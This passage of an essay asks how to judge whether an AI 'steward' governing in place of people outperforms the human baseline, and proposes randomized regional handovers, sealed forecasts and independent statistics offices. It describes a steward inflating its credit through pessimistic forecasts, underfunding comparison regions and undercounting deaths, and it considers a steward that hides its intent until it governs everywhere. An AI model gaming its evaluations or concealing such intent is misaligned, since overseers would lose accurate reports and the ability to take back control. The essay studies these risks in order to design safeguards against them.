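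The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò goes further in *How Colonialism Preempted Modernity in Africa* (2010). He argues that in the nineteenth century many West Africans, often Christian converts and people whom the British navy had freed from slave ships, were already taking up modern ideas of individual rights, representative government and the rule of law. Colonial administrators then pushed them aside and ruled through chiefs, preserving what they took to be African tradition. Táíwò calls this "sociocryonics", the freezing of a society. On the Gold Coast, in what is now Ghana, the Fante Confederation wrote a constitution in 1871 that provided for schools and roads, and British officials arrested the Confederation's ministers.

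If Táíwò is right, the baseline of stagnation is partly a product of colonial rule, because administrators stopped a change that was under way. Later observers then took the stalled society as evidence of how Africans would have lived without colonial rule. But his examples come largely from the coast, and it is hard to know how far or how fast the change would have spread inland.

*The Case for Colonialism* (2017), by the political scientist Bruce Gilley, is the best-known recent defence of colonial rule. Its journal withdrew it after the editor received threats of violence. Gilley complains that critics list the violence and injustice of colonial rule without asking how much there would have been otherwise. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to his own side. For comparison he suggests countries without a significant colonial history, including Ethiopia, Liberia, Thailand and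 Haiti, but Haiti was a French slave colony until 1804. Japan also kept its independence, and it industrialized. Countries that escaped conquest were unusual to begin with, and they still had to live in a world of empires.

James Feyrer and Bruce Sacerdote found better evidence for defenders of colonial rule in 2009. They compared islands that Europeans had colonized for different lengths of time, a difference due partly to the winds that carried sailing ships, and found that longer colonization went with higher income today. This is a reason not to assume that colonial rule lowered income everywhere. But on some of these islands most of the original inhabitants died, and the income of today's residents does not measure that loss.

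### Credit for catastrophes that never happened

A steward's supporters might argue that a few points on an index hardly matter, because without the steward there would have been a nuclear war or an engineered plague. If neither occurs in twenty years, the credit the steward deserves depends on how likely such a catastrophe would have been under human rule.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about one in six over the next century. If that risk is the same in every year, people had a good chance of getting through twenty years on their own:

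(5/6)^(20/100) = 0.964

A perfect steward removes all risk, so quiet years are certain under it. They are therefore 1/0.964, or about 1.04, times as likely under a perfect steward as under one no safer than people. The last column below shows how confident an evaluator should be that the steward is perfect if she began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely.

| Risk under human rule | Chance of twenty quiet years | Ratio | Confidence afterwards |
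|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 per century | 96% | 1.04 | 51% |
| 1% a year | 82% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 10% a year | 12% | 8.2 | 89% |

At a risk of one in six per century, the ratio would take more than 1,600 years without a catastrophe to reach 20. A dangerous steward would probably have a clean record too. If it doubled the risk to one in three per century, it would still have a 92% chance of avoiding a catastrophe in its first twenty years.

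Twenty years without a catastrophe are strong evidence that the steward reduced the risk only if human rule was extremely dangerous, and assuming that it was also multiplies the steward's credit. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. A perfect steward saves an expected 290 million lives over twenty years if the risk under human rule is one in six per century, and about 7 billion if it is 10% a year. Even at the lower risk, a steward that removed the danger would deserve great credit, but twenty years without a catastrophe would be very little evidence that it had.

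Much of Ord's one-in-six estimate comes from AI. He puts the risk from AI that doesn't share human values at one in ten, and the other dangers, mainly engineered pandemics and unforeseen threats, total roughly 8% over the century. If the baseline includes only those other dangers, people had a 98% chance of twenty years without an existential catastrophe, and the ratio falls to 1.02.

The human-led baseline should include the risk from AI if people would have gone on building AI systems they couldn't control. But Bentham's Bulldog wants a handover only after people have strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming. A society with that evidence would already have overcome much of the danger, and it could have used the same AI as an adviser. If supporters of the handover assume the problem is solved when they argue for it, they can't also credit the steward with removing that danger.

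An evaluator can learn more from events that happen often enough to count, such as false nuclear alarms and escapes of dangerous germs from laboratories. If these become much rarer under the steward than in comparable years of human rule, she has some evidence that the larger risk has fallen too, though she would have to check that the steward wasn't just reporting fewer of them.

### Lowering the baseline without lying

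If people renew a steward's authority according to its measured credit, the steward can improve its score by raising the outcome Y or by lowering the estimated baseline B̂. A one-point change in either improves the score equally. Lowering the baseline may well be easier, and the steward can do so without saying anything false.

In forest carbon, much of the opportunity to inflate credit came from flexible rules, which let developers choose the forecast that paid best while following every rule. *Demystifying voluntary carbon credits* (West et al., 2025) argues that this flexibility left ample room for manipulation and gave the industry perverse incentives. Swinfield and colleagues found that for most projects a different approved method, or different settings for the same one, could have produced a more credible estimate than the developers' own.

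A steward that simulates its own baseline has similar freedom, possibly even before the handover, when it is still an adviser and people ask it how the next twenty years will go if they stay in charge. Suppose defensible forecasts of the index range from 110 to 130 and it says 112. That forecast makes a handover more attractive. It may also become the baseline afterwards, in which case a steward that brings the index to 120 appears to have added 8 points. An AI whose training rewarded it for winning people's trust might give such forecasts simply because it had learned to be pessimistic about its rivals.

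A steward could also make the comparison worse. West and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately degrade the control areas to make a forest project look effective. Suppose a steward governs most of a country, while a few provinces stay under human rule as a comparison, and the steward decides how much money and which advisers those provinces receive. If neglect lowers them from 125 to 105 while the steward's part of the country is at 120, the steward gets a credit of 15 instead of a shortfall of 5.

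The neglect might not be deliberate. A steward that judges every budget by its immediate benefit would have little reason to fund parliaments that no longer decide much, or to train officials who will never take charge. After a generation, human institutions would be weaker and officials out of practice, so anyone who asked how people would manage without the steward would conclude that they would manage badly. The colonial administrators reached a similar conclusion after they had pushed Africa's modernizers aside.

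Comparing the steward with what human government could manage now is right for people deciding whether to take back control next year. It is the wrong baseline for crediting the handover, because the handover caused part of the decline in what human government can manage. If human government would have reached 125 without the handover but could now manage only 105, keeping a steward that achieves 120 is 15 points better than switching it off. But the result is still 5 points worse than if the handover had never happened, so the handover was a mistake.

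The incentive to inflate credit also exists before the handover. Swinfield and colleagues point out that regions may join a carbon scheme just when they expect deforestation to fall, or may clear more forest because they expect to join. The company that built a steward might likewise prefer to start in a country that is about to recover, where a baseline drawn from the bad years would give the steward too much credit.

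### How poor is the human default?

Some people who argue for a handover sincerely expect humans to govern badly, and they may be right. Bentham's Bulldog bases his low estimate partly on history, quoting Evan Williams's challenge to name one past society that didn't discriminate oppressively, start needless wars or approve of torture. He thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. He doubts that AI advisers would help enough, because people who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. People would probably respond the same way to advice about the suffering of wild animals or digital minds.

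He therefore rejects letting people consult AI but keep the final decision. Giving a complete amateur a veto over chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve Carlsen's play.

The history of people's terrible mistakes is a good reason not to assume that people with wise advisers would govern wisely. People also corrected some of those mistakes, and a fair baseline has to include the corrections. They abolished legal slavery and cut child mortality without a steward. Bentham's Bulldog grants that human decisions have improved dramatically, and only doubts that they will improve enough in time. Because the examples concern particular failings, pessimism about one indicator also shouldn't lower the baseline for the others. Someone can agree that people will go on neglecting wild animals and still expect them to save more children every year.

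The comparison with Carlsen assumes what the evaluator is trying to find out. We know he is better than an amateur because he has won many games with an agreed result. He also has, in effect, a measured baseline, because his opponents play the same game under the same rules. And as Bentham's Bulldog himself says, a person working with a chess engine could once do better than a stronger engine alone.

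Admirers of human government can make the opposite mistake. They may compare the steward with governments that fight no wars and listen to their scientists. In the identity, B̂ is then above B, the baseline error is negative, and a good steward seems to fail. Suppose people would reach 125 in peacetime but had a 10% chance of a war that would leave them at 60. The expected baseline is

0.9 × 125 + 0.1 × 60 = 118.5

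and a steward that reaches 120 and keeps the peace earns a credit of 1.5. An evaluator who left out the war would report a shortfall of 5. This is an easy mistake for anyone who extends a peaceful trend. In 1913 it would have produced a forecast for Europe with no world war in it.

A baseline that is too low may persuade people to keep a bad steward, and one that is too high may persuade them to reject a good one. Which error is worse depends largely on whether people can undo it. If they can hand over power later but can't take it back, accepting a bad steward is worse. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human rule can be hard to undo too, since people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. That is true, but most of those institutions eventually ended, and nobody knows whether a steward's rule would. This is a reason to demand more evidence before a handover, not to exaggerate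 how well people would govern.

### Independent authors and several baselines

The obvious remedy is to stop anyone who gains from a pessimistic baseline from setting it. Under newer carbon rules, independent data providers calculate a baseline for a whole region from its average deforestation over five or six years, so developers can no longer choose a convenient reference area. Swinfield and colleagues consider this critical but insufficient, because the baseline is still a forecast. In regions outside the schemes, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. The researchers would rather issue credits only after comparing a project with similar unprotected forest over the same years.

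Verra objects that its critics assume perfect foresight, which nobody has, and it recalibrates its baselines every four to six years. For a steward, both recalibration and Swinfield's remedy depend on places that people still govern. If the steward governs everywhere, all new data come from life under the steward, and recalibrating the baseline with them would remove part of the steward's effect, good or bad, from the estimate.

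Independence also has to cover more than money. An economist with no stake in the steward may still depend on it for data, computing time or permission to work. The safest authors would be several groups that hold different views about the handover and whose funding the steward doesn't control.

Their baselines will differ, and the evaluator should publish all of them, because a reader who sees only one estimate will be far too confident in it. Mitchard and colleagues point out that, in one study, West's estimates of how far the African forest projects had succeeded were 0%, 16% and 50%, depending on the method.

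Publishing a range can also be manipulated, because a supporter of the steward can widen it by adding an absurdly pessimistic baseline. The groups should therefore agree on the list of baselines before the handover and drop any method that fails to predict earlier years. The evaluator also shouldn't average the remaining baselines. If they are 110 and 130, their average of 120 would suggest that a steward with an outcome of 120 made no difference, when the groups disagree about whether it did great good or great harm.

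### The break-even baseline

The evaluator can also work backwards. Instead of estimating how people would have done, she calculates how well they would have *had* to do for the steward's credit to be exactly zero. This is the break-even baseline. In the earlier example, child mortality fell from 36 to 20 per 1,000 in fifteen years under the steward, so the break-even yearly decline r satisfies

36 × (1 − r)¹⁵ = 20

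r = 1 − (20/36)^(1/15) = 3.8%

Nobody has to forecast anything to obtain this number, so neither the steward nor its opponents can shift it by choosing a different model.

The next question is whether people would have beaten 3.8%, and there is some evidence on this. In Lange and Klasen's figures for six developing regions, child mortality fell clearly faster than that in only one region in the 1990s, but in five in the 2000s. Anyone who credits the steward has to explain why people with better medicine and AI advisers would have fallen back to the pace of the 1990s. There may be a good explanation, such as a new epidemic or health measures that had already reached nearly every child, and stating it would at least let others check it.

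The same calculation can cover catastrophes. Suppose a steward brings the index to 120 and removes all risk of extinction, while people would have reached 125 if they survived. If extinction counts as zero, the two are equal when the human risk of extinction over the twenty years is 4%. That is slightly higher than Ord's estimate of one in six per century implies, and more than twice the risk that remains when AI is excluded. On Ord's full estimate, people would have been slightly better off governing themselves, but a modest increase in the estimated risk would reverse that conclusion. The break-even risk would be much lower if the calculation also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent.

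A break-even figure is only as reliable as the observed outcome. If the true child mortality rate after fifteen years were 22 instead of 20, the break-even decline would be 3.2% a year, and at 18 it would be 4.5%. These rates match quite different decades in the historical record. A steward that also ran the statistics office could therefore improve its score by failing to count one child's death in ten, without changing the baseline.

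## Collecting the evidence before a handover

People have to arrange independent death records, a comparison group and a forecast while they still govern. If the steward keeps the only records of who died, nobody can check the death count ten years later. By then it is also too late to set aside a comparison group or to forecast the decade without hindsight. No country has prepared for a handover to an AI, so the plan here draws on trials of anti-poverty programmes, vaccines and AI advisers.

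### Fixing the question and depositing forecasts

People should begin by writing down the indicators. For child mortality, that means naming the survey, the age limit, the dates of comparison and the difference that would count as a success. They should also describe the human-led baseline, including which AI tools human governments would have and whether those governments would get each new version. If people make these choices after the results are in, both sides will favour the indicators that suit them.

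Economists already do something like this for ordinary randomized trials. They deposit their plans in the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's public database, where readers can later see any changes to them.

Next, several groups whose funding the steward doesn't control should forecast each indicator for every region, assuming people stay in charge. Each forecast needs a central figure and a range. The groups can keep their forecasts secret and publish only a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Secrecy prevents the groups from copying each other and the steward from concentrating on the forecasts that are easiest to beat.

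A group could avoid ever being wrong by giving an enormous range, so the evaluator needs a score that penalizes width. A standard one, for ranges that should contain the outcome 90% of the time, is

score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

Lower scores are better. If child mortality turns out to be 22 per 1,000, a group that forecast 16 to 24 scores 8, and a group that forecast 19 to 21 scores 2 + 20 = 22.

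The evaluator can score the forecasts only in regions that people still govern. But if a lottery chose those regions, she can use the forecast errors there to correct the forecasts everywhere else. Suppose the forecasts average 20 deaths per 1,000 in both sets of regions, and the later figures are 18 where people govern and 17 where the steward does. Based on the forecasts alone, the steward would get credit for preventing 3 deaths per 1,000. But the forecasts were 2 too high where people governed, and because the regions were chosen by lottery, the error is likely to be similar where the steward governed. The corrected credit is therefore 1 death per 1,000.

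### Handing over regions in random order

People can hand over a country a few regions at a time, in an order chosen by lottery, rather than all at once. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design, after the shape the steward's regions make in a table of regions by time period.

| Regions | Years 1–3 | Years 4–6 | Years 7–9 | Years 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Steward | Steward | Steward | Steward |
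| Second group | People | Steward | Steward | Steward |
| Third group | People | People | Steward | Steward |
| Reserved | People | People | People | People |

The lottery prevents regions from joining at their lowest point, when they would probably have recovered anyway. The evaluator can then fit the model

y = a + b + τD

Here y is the indicator for one region in one year, a is a fixed level for that region, and b is the effect of that year on all regions. D is 1 if the steward governs the region and 0 if people do, and τ is the steward's effect. A worldwide recession in year 5 would hit every row of the table, so its effect would be part of b, not τ. This version assumes the steward achieves as much in its first year as in its twelfth. Since that is unlikely, she should estimate a separate τ for each number of years since the handover.

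Mexico's national programme Progresa came close to this design in the late 1990s. It paid poor rural families if their children attended school at least 85% of the time and the family had preventive medical care. As J-PAL's *Using a Randomized Experiment to Evaluate the Impact of PROGRESA* explains, the government lacked the money and staff to enrol every eligible community at once. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 began receiving payments in 1998, and the other 186 waited.

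School enrolment rose by 14 percentage points among 14-year-old boys. It did not change significantly among 10-year-olds, nearly all of whom were already in school. The programme also had a spillover effect, raising children's wages by about 6% because fewer children were available for work. In *Conditional Cash Transfers*, Parker and Todd (2017) say that the programme became a model for many of the more than sixty countries with similar schemes, largely because of this evaluation.

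Accounts conflict over whether the lottery decided which villages had to wait, or only which villages the researchers would study from the earlier and later phases that officials had already set. Faulkner (2016), an evaluation consultant, argues that the assignment was not random and that the researchers ignored both selective dropout and migration from control villages to treated ones. The two sets of villages looked alike on average before the payments began, which is somewhat reassuring, but people planning a handover should still draw the lots in public from a published list.

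Mexico's control villages joined the programme within about two years. Faulkner says officials ended the comparison early under pressure from local authorities in those villages, although the original plan also had them joining by the end of 2000. Either way, researchers could no longer use the lottery to compare a childhood with the payments to one without them. In *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Improve Economic Outcomes in the Next Generation?*, Parker and Vogl (2023) estimated the lasting effects using children's ages and how early the programme had reached different areas.

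### Reserved regions, independent records and an end date

Without the bottom row of the stepped-wedge table, the steward would govern every region from year 7, leaving no human-led regions for comparison. People should therefore use the same lottery to reserve some regions that they will keep governing. These regions represent the human-led baseline only if their governments have AI advisers that are as capable as the steward and are upgraded at the same time. People should fix the formula for these regions' budgets beforehand, so that the steward can't underfund them. The reserved regions also keep a supply of experienced officials, whom people would need if they ever wanted to take back control elsewhere.

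The records must stay outside the steward's control too. A separate statistics office, with its own staff and enough money for the whole trial, can check the steward's figures with a second count. Suppose its staff visit households in a sample of districts and find 200 child deaths, of which the steward's register contains 180. The register then includes about 90% of deaths, so a registered total of 9,000 suggests a true total of about 10,000. The estimate will be too low if both counts miss the same remote families. The office should run the same check in the reserved regions, because human officials miss deaths as well.

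The law should set a date on which power returns to people unless they vote to renew the steward's authority. Otherwise, the steward stays in power whenever people can't agree on an alternative. The first term should be long enough for the indicators to be informative, perhaps ten years for economic growth. The date is useless if people can no longer enforce it, so they should rehearse the return early by taking back control of one or two regions while human officials still have recent experience of governing.

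### Varying the share of regions the steward governs

Even when regions are assigned at random, the steward's rule in one region can affect its neighbours. Evaluators can measure some of that effect with a two-lottery design that Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran described in 2008. The first lottery sets the share of regions the steward will govern in each cluster, such as a group of neighbouring countries. The second chooses which regions those are. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) gives an example in which the share is two-thirds in half of the clusters and one-third in the rest.

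Suppose the index of how well people live then reaches these invented values.

| Share the steward governs | Its regions | Human-governed regions | Cluster average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 121 | 113 | 118.3 |
| One-third | 118 | 111 | 113.3 |

Hudgens and Halloran define four effects, which *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) summarizes. In this example:

- The direct effect of being governed, when the steward has two-thirds of the cluster, is 121 − 113 = 8.
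- The indirect effect on human-governed regions of having more governed neighbours is 113 − 111 = 2.
- The total effect combines them: 121 − 111 = 10.
- The overall effect on the average region, of raising the share from one-third to two-thirds, is 118.3 − 113.3 = 5.

An evaluator who compared only neighbouring regions would see the 8 and miss the 2.

The indirect effect can be larger than the direct effect. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) reproduces Hudgens and Halloran's illustration, a hypothetical trial of cholera vaccines in which some communities vaccinate 50% of people and others 30%. The direct effect is 1.30. The indirect effect, which comes from living among more vaccinated people, is 2.81, more than two-thirds of the total of 4.11.

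Researchers who use this design usually assume that only the share of treated neighbours matters, not which ones they are. That is doubtful for a steward, because governing the region with the main port would affect a cluster more than governing some farmland would. The design also depends on spillovers stopping at the edge of each cluster. Adding clusters where the steward governs nothing would give a better baseline, but anything that affects the whole world, such as cheaper medicines, would still reach them.

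### How many regions are enough

Before holding the lottery, people should calculate how small an effect it could detect. With n regions in each of two groups,

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × SD × √(2/n)

SD is the standard deviation of the outcome between regions. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the conventional 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If the outcome is average yearly growth and its SD is 1.5 percentage points, the results are as follows.

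| Regions in each group | Smallest detectable effect (points of growth a year) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.8 |
| 141 | 0.5 |

(The formula slightly flatters very small trials. With six regions in each group, the exact figure is nearer 2.7.)

More than half the time, a trial with six regions in each group would miss an effect of 1.5 points, Jones and Olken's figure for an unusually good leader. It would also exaggerate any effect it detected, because an estimate has to reach about 1.7 points to be significant. If the steward's true effect were 0.8 points, every significant positive result would be more than double that.

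If the deposited forecasts explain half of the variation in growth between regions, the evaluator can compare each region with its own forecast. This reduces the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.06 and the smallest detectable effect with six regions in each group from 2.4 to 1.7. A government that likes the steward will be tempted to give it most of the regions, but an uneven split makes effects harder to detect. If the steward governs ten of the twelve regions and people keep two, the smallest detectable effect without the forecasts rises from 2.4 to about 3.3.

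Adding regions helps less if the same chance events affect them all, as often happens with provinces of one country. It also does little to improve estimates of spillovers, which depend mainly on the number of clusters. With 120 regions in twelve clusters, the estimate of the direct effect would compare sixty regions with sixty others, but the estimate of spillovers would compare only six clusters with six others.

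### Trials of AI in government

Governments have begun to run randomized trials of AI as an adviser to officials. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial in Pakistan that randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, got access to JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani laws and court rulings, and training in how to use it. Another 180 got the chatbot but only a general course on technology and law. The control group of 182 took the general course without the chatbot.

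The trained judges logged in about 56 more times than the control group, and the untrained judges about 10 more times. Districts with more trained judges also resolved more cases. The increase was 6.3% where about a fifth of the judges had been assigned to the training, and appeals did not become more common.

This is encouraging evidence that an AI adviser can help a court system, but it is weaker than the size of the trial suggests. Court records cover whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of judges assigned to early training. They couldn't use the control group for that estimate, because its course began in 2025 and the court figures end in 2024. Judges volunteered for the trial, and districts with many volunteers may have been improving anyway, although the researchers found no sign of this in earlier years. The effect is also suspiciously large. If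 a fifth of a district's judges produced the whole 6.3% increase, each of them resolved about 30% more cases while opening the chatbot about one and a half times a week.

The public registry shows some of the changes to the trial. The researchers had registered 979 judges, and when more signed up they held a second lottery for another 580. They added the number of resolved cases as an outcome after registration and disclosed this in the paper. This addition may well be innocent, since they say the records were not available earlier, but a steward's supporter who could also add outcomes late could pick whichever indicator had improved.

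The control group was small because the judicial academy that ran the courses wanted more judges to have the tool. By the formula above, the main comparison between trained and control judges is only about as precise as one with 630 judges split evenly. Even in the control group, 55% of judges said in a later survey that they used generative AI frequently. The share was about 13 points higher among trained judges. Mehmood and colleagues found no clear increase among judges who got the chatbot without the training, but they calculated that this comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 17 points or more. It could easily have missed an effect as large as the one they found in the trained group.

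Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, evaluated 4,752 child protection referrals in Northampton County, in the United States. A lottery determined whether supervisors saw an algorithm's risk score. When they saw it, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster placements, and there were fewer later referrals for maltreatment. The trial covered fewer cases than Pakistan's courts handle, but its conclusion needs fewer assumptions than the one about those courts because the lottery and the outcomes concern the same cases. A referral is only a report, however, and some maltreatment goes unreported.

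Other results are less impressive. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed research on AI in the courts and concluded that these tools have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An adviser may change little partly because officials can ignore it. In another child-protection experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), workers could choose whether to consult the algorithm, and did so in at least 73% of their decisions.

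Because people kept the final decision in these trials, the results help an evaluator estimate the human-led baseline but don't measure what a handover adds to it. To measure that, a trial would need the AI to decide one group of cases itself and officials to decide another group with the same AI as an adviser. Parking fines or small licence applications would be a sensible place to start because the stakes are low. Bentham's Bulldog also wants AIs to prove themselves on low-stakes decisions first.

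### Objections to a regional trial

A lottery may withhold a good government from people who badly need one. The World Bank's *Taking Ethical Validity Seriously* says of trials in general that people on the spot can often see that a trial is helping some people who don't need it and withholding help from some who do. In defence of trials, the Center for Global Development argues that a control group loses nothing it would otherwise have had, and a post on the evaluators' blog AEA365 argues that a lottery is the fairest way to choose when a programme can't serve everyone.

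The second reply works for Progresa but not very well for a steward. Mexico could not pay every family at once, whereas copying software is cheap, and a government might be able to install a steward everywhere within a month. The better justification for reserved regions is that nobody yet knows whether the steward helps. This justification weakens as good results come in, so the plan should state in advance how strong the evidence must be before reserved regions may vote to join. The regions that go first deserve at least as much concern, because they suffer if the steward turns out to be bad.

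Reserved regions could also come to depend on the steward for medicines and advice. The evaluator can require officials to log the steward's advice, and two-stage randomization can measure part of the spillover, but after twenty years the reserved regions would still only show how human governments do with a steward next door. People would also move between regions, so she should count them by where they lived on the day of the lottery.

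Sealed forecasts become less reliable over time because they can't account for later events, such as a war that begins in year six. The groups can partly solve this by depositing their models along with their forecasts. The evaluator can then rerun the models with events that the steward plainly didn't cause, such as an earthquake. A war is harder to handle, since the steward might have caused it or failed to prevent it. After the first decade, the evaluator should probably rely more on the reserved regions, but keep the original forecasts on file to show what the revisions changed.

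The trial is least informative about whether the steward would keep behaving well once nobody could remove it. Suppose it governs fifty regions for ten years and never tries to seize power. A standard rule puts the upper limit on the yearly risk per region at about 3 divided by the number of region-years without an attempt, here 3/500, or 0.6%. The rule assumes that each year in each region is an independent test. But copies of one AI share the same motives, so on this question the fifty regions may amount to a single observation. A steward that was waiting until it governed everywhere would produce the same record.

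Bentham's Bulldog suggests two kinds of evidence about an AI's motives: consistently friendly behaviour in important situations where it could misbehave, and interpretability research, which tries to identify motives from the AI's internal workings. A regional trial can supply only the first, and only if the steward believes it could get away with misbehaving.

People could instead make the trial's conditions permanent. They would keep some regions under human rule, along with the independent statistics office and the renewal votes, so that the steward never governs everyone or goes unobserved. If the steward is 5 index points better than human government, keeping a tenth of the population under human rule would lower the average score by half a point.
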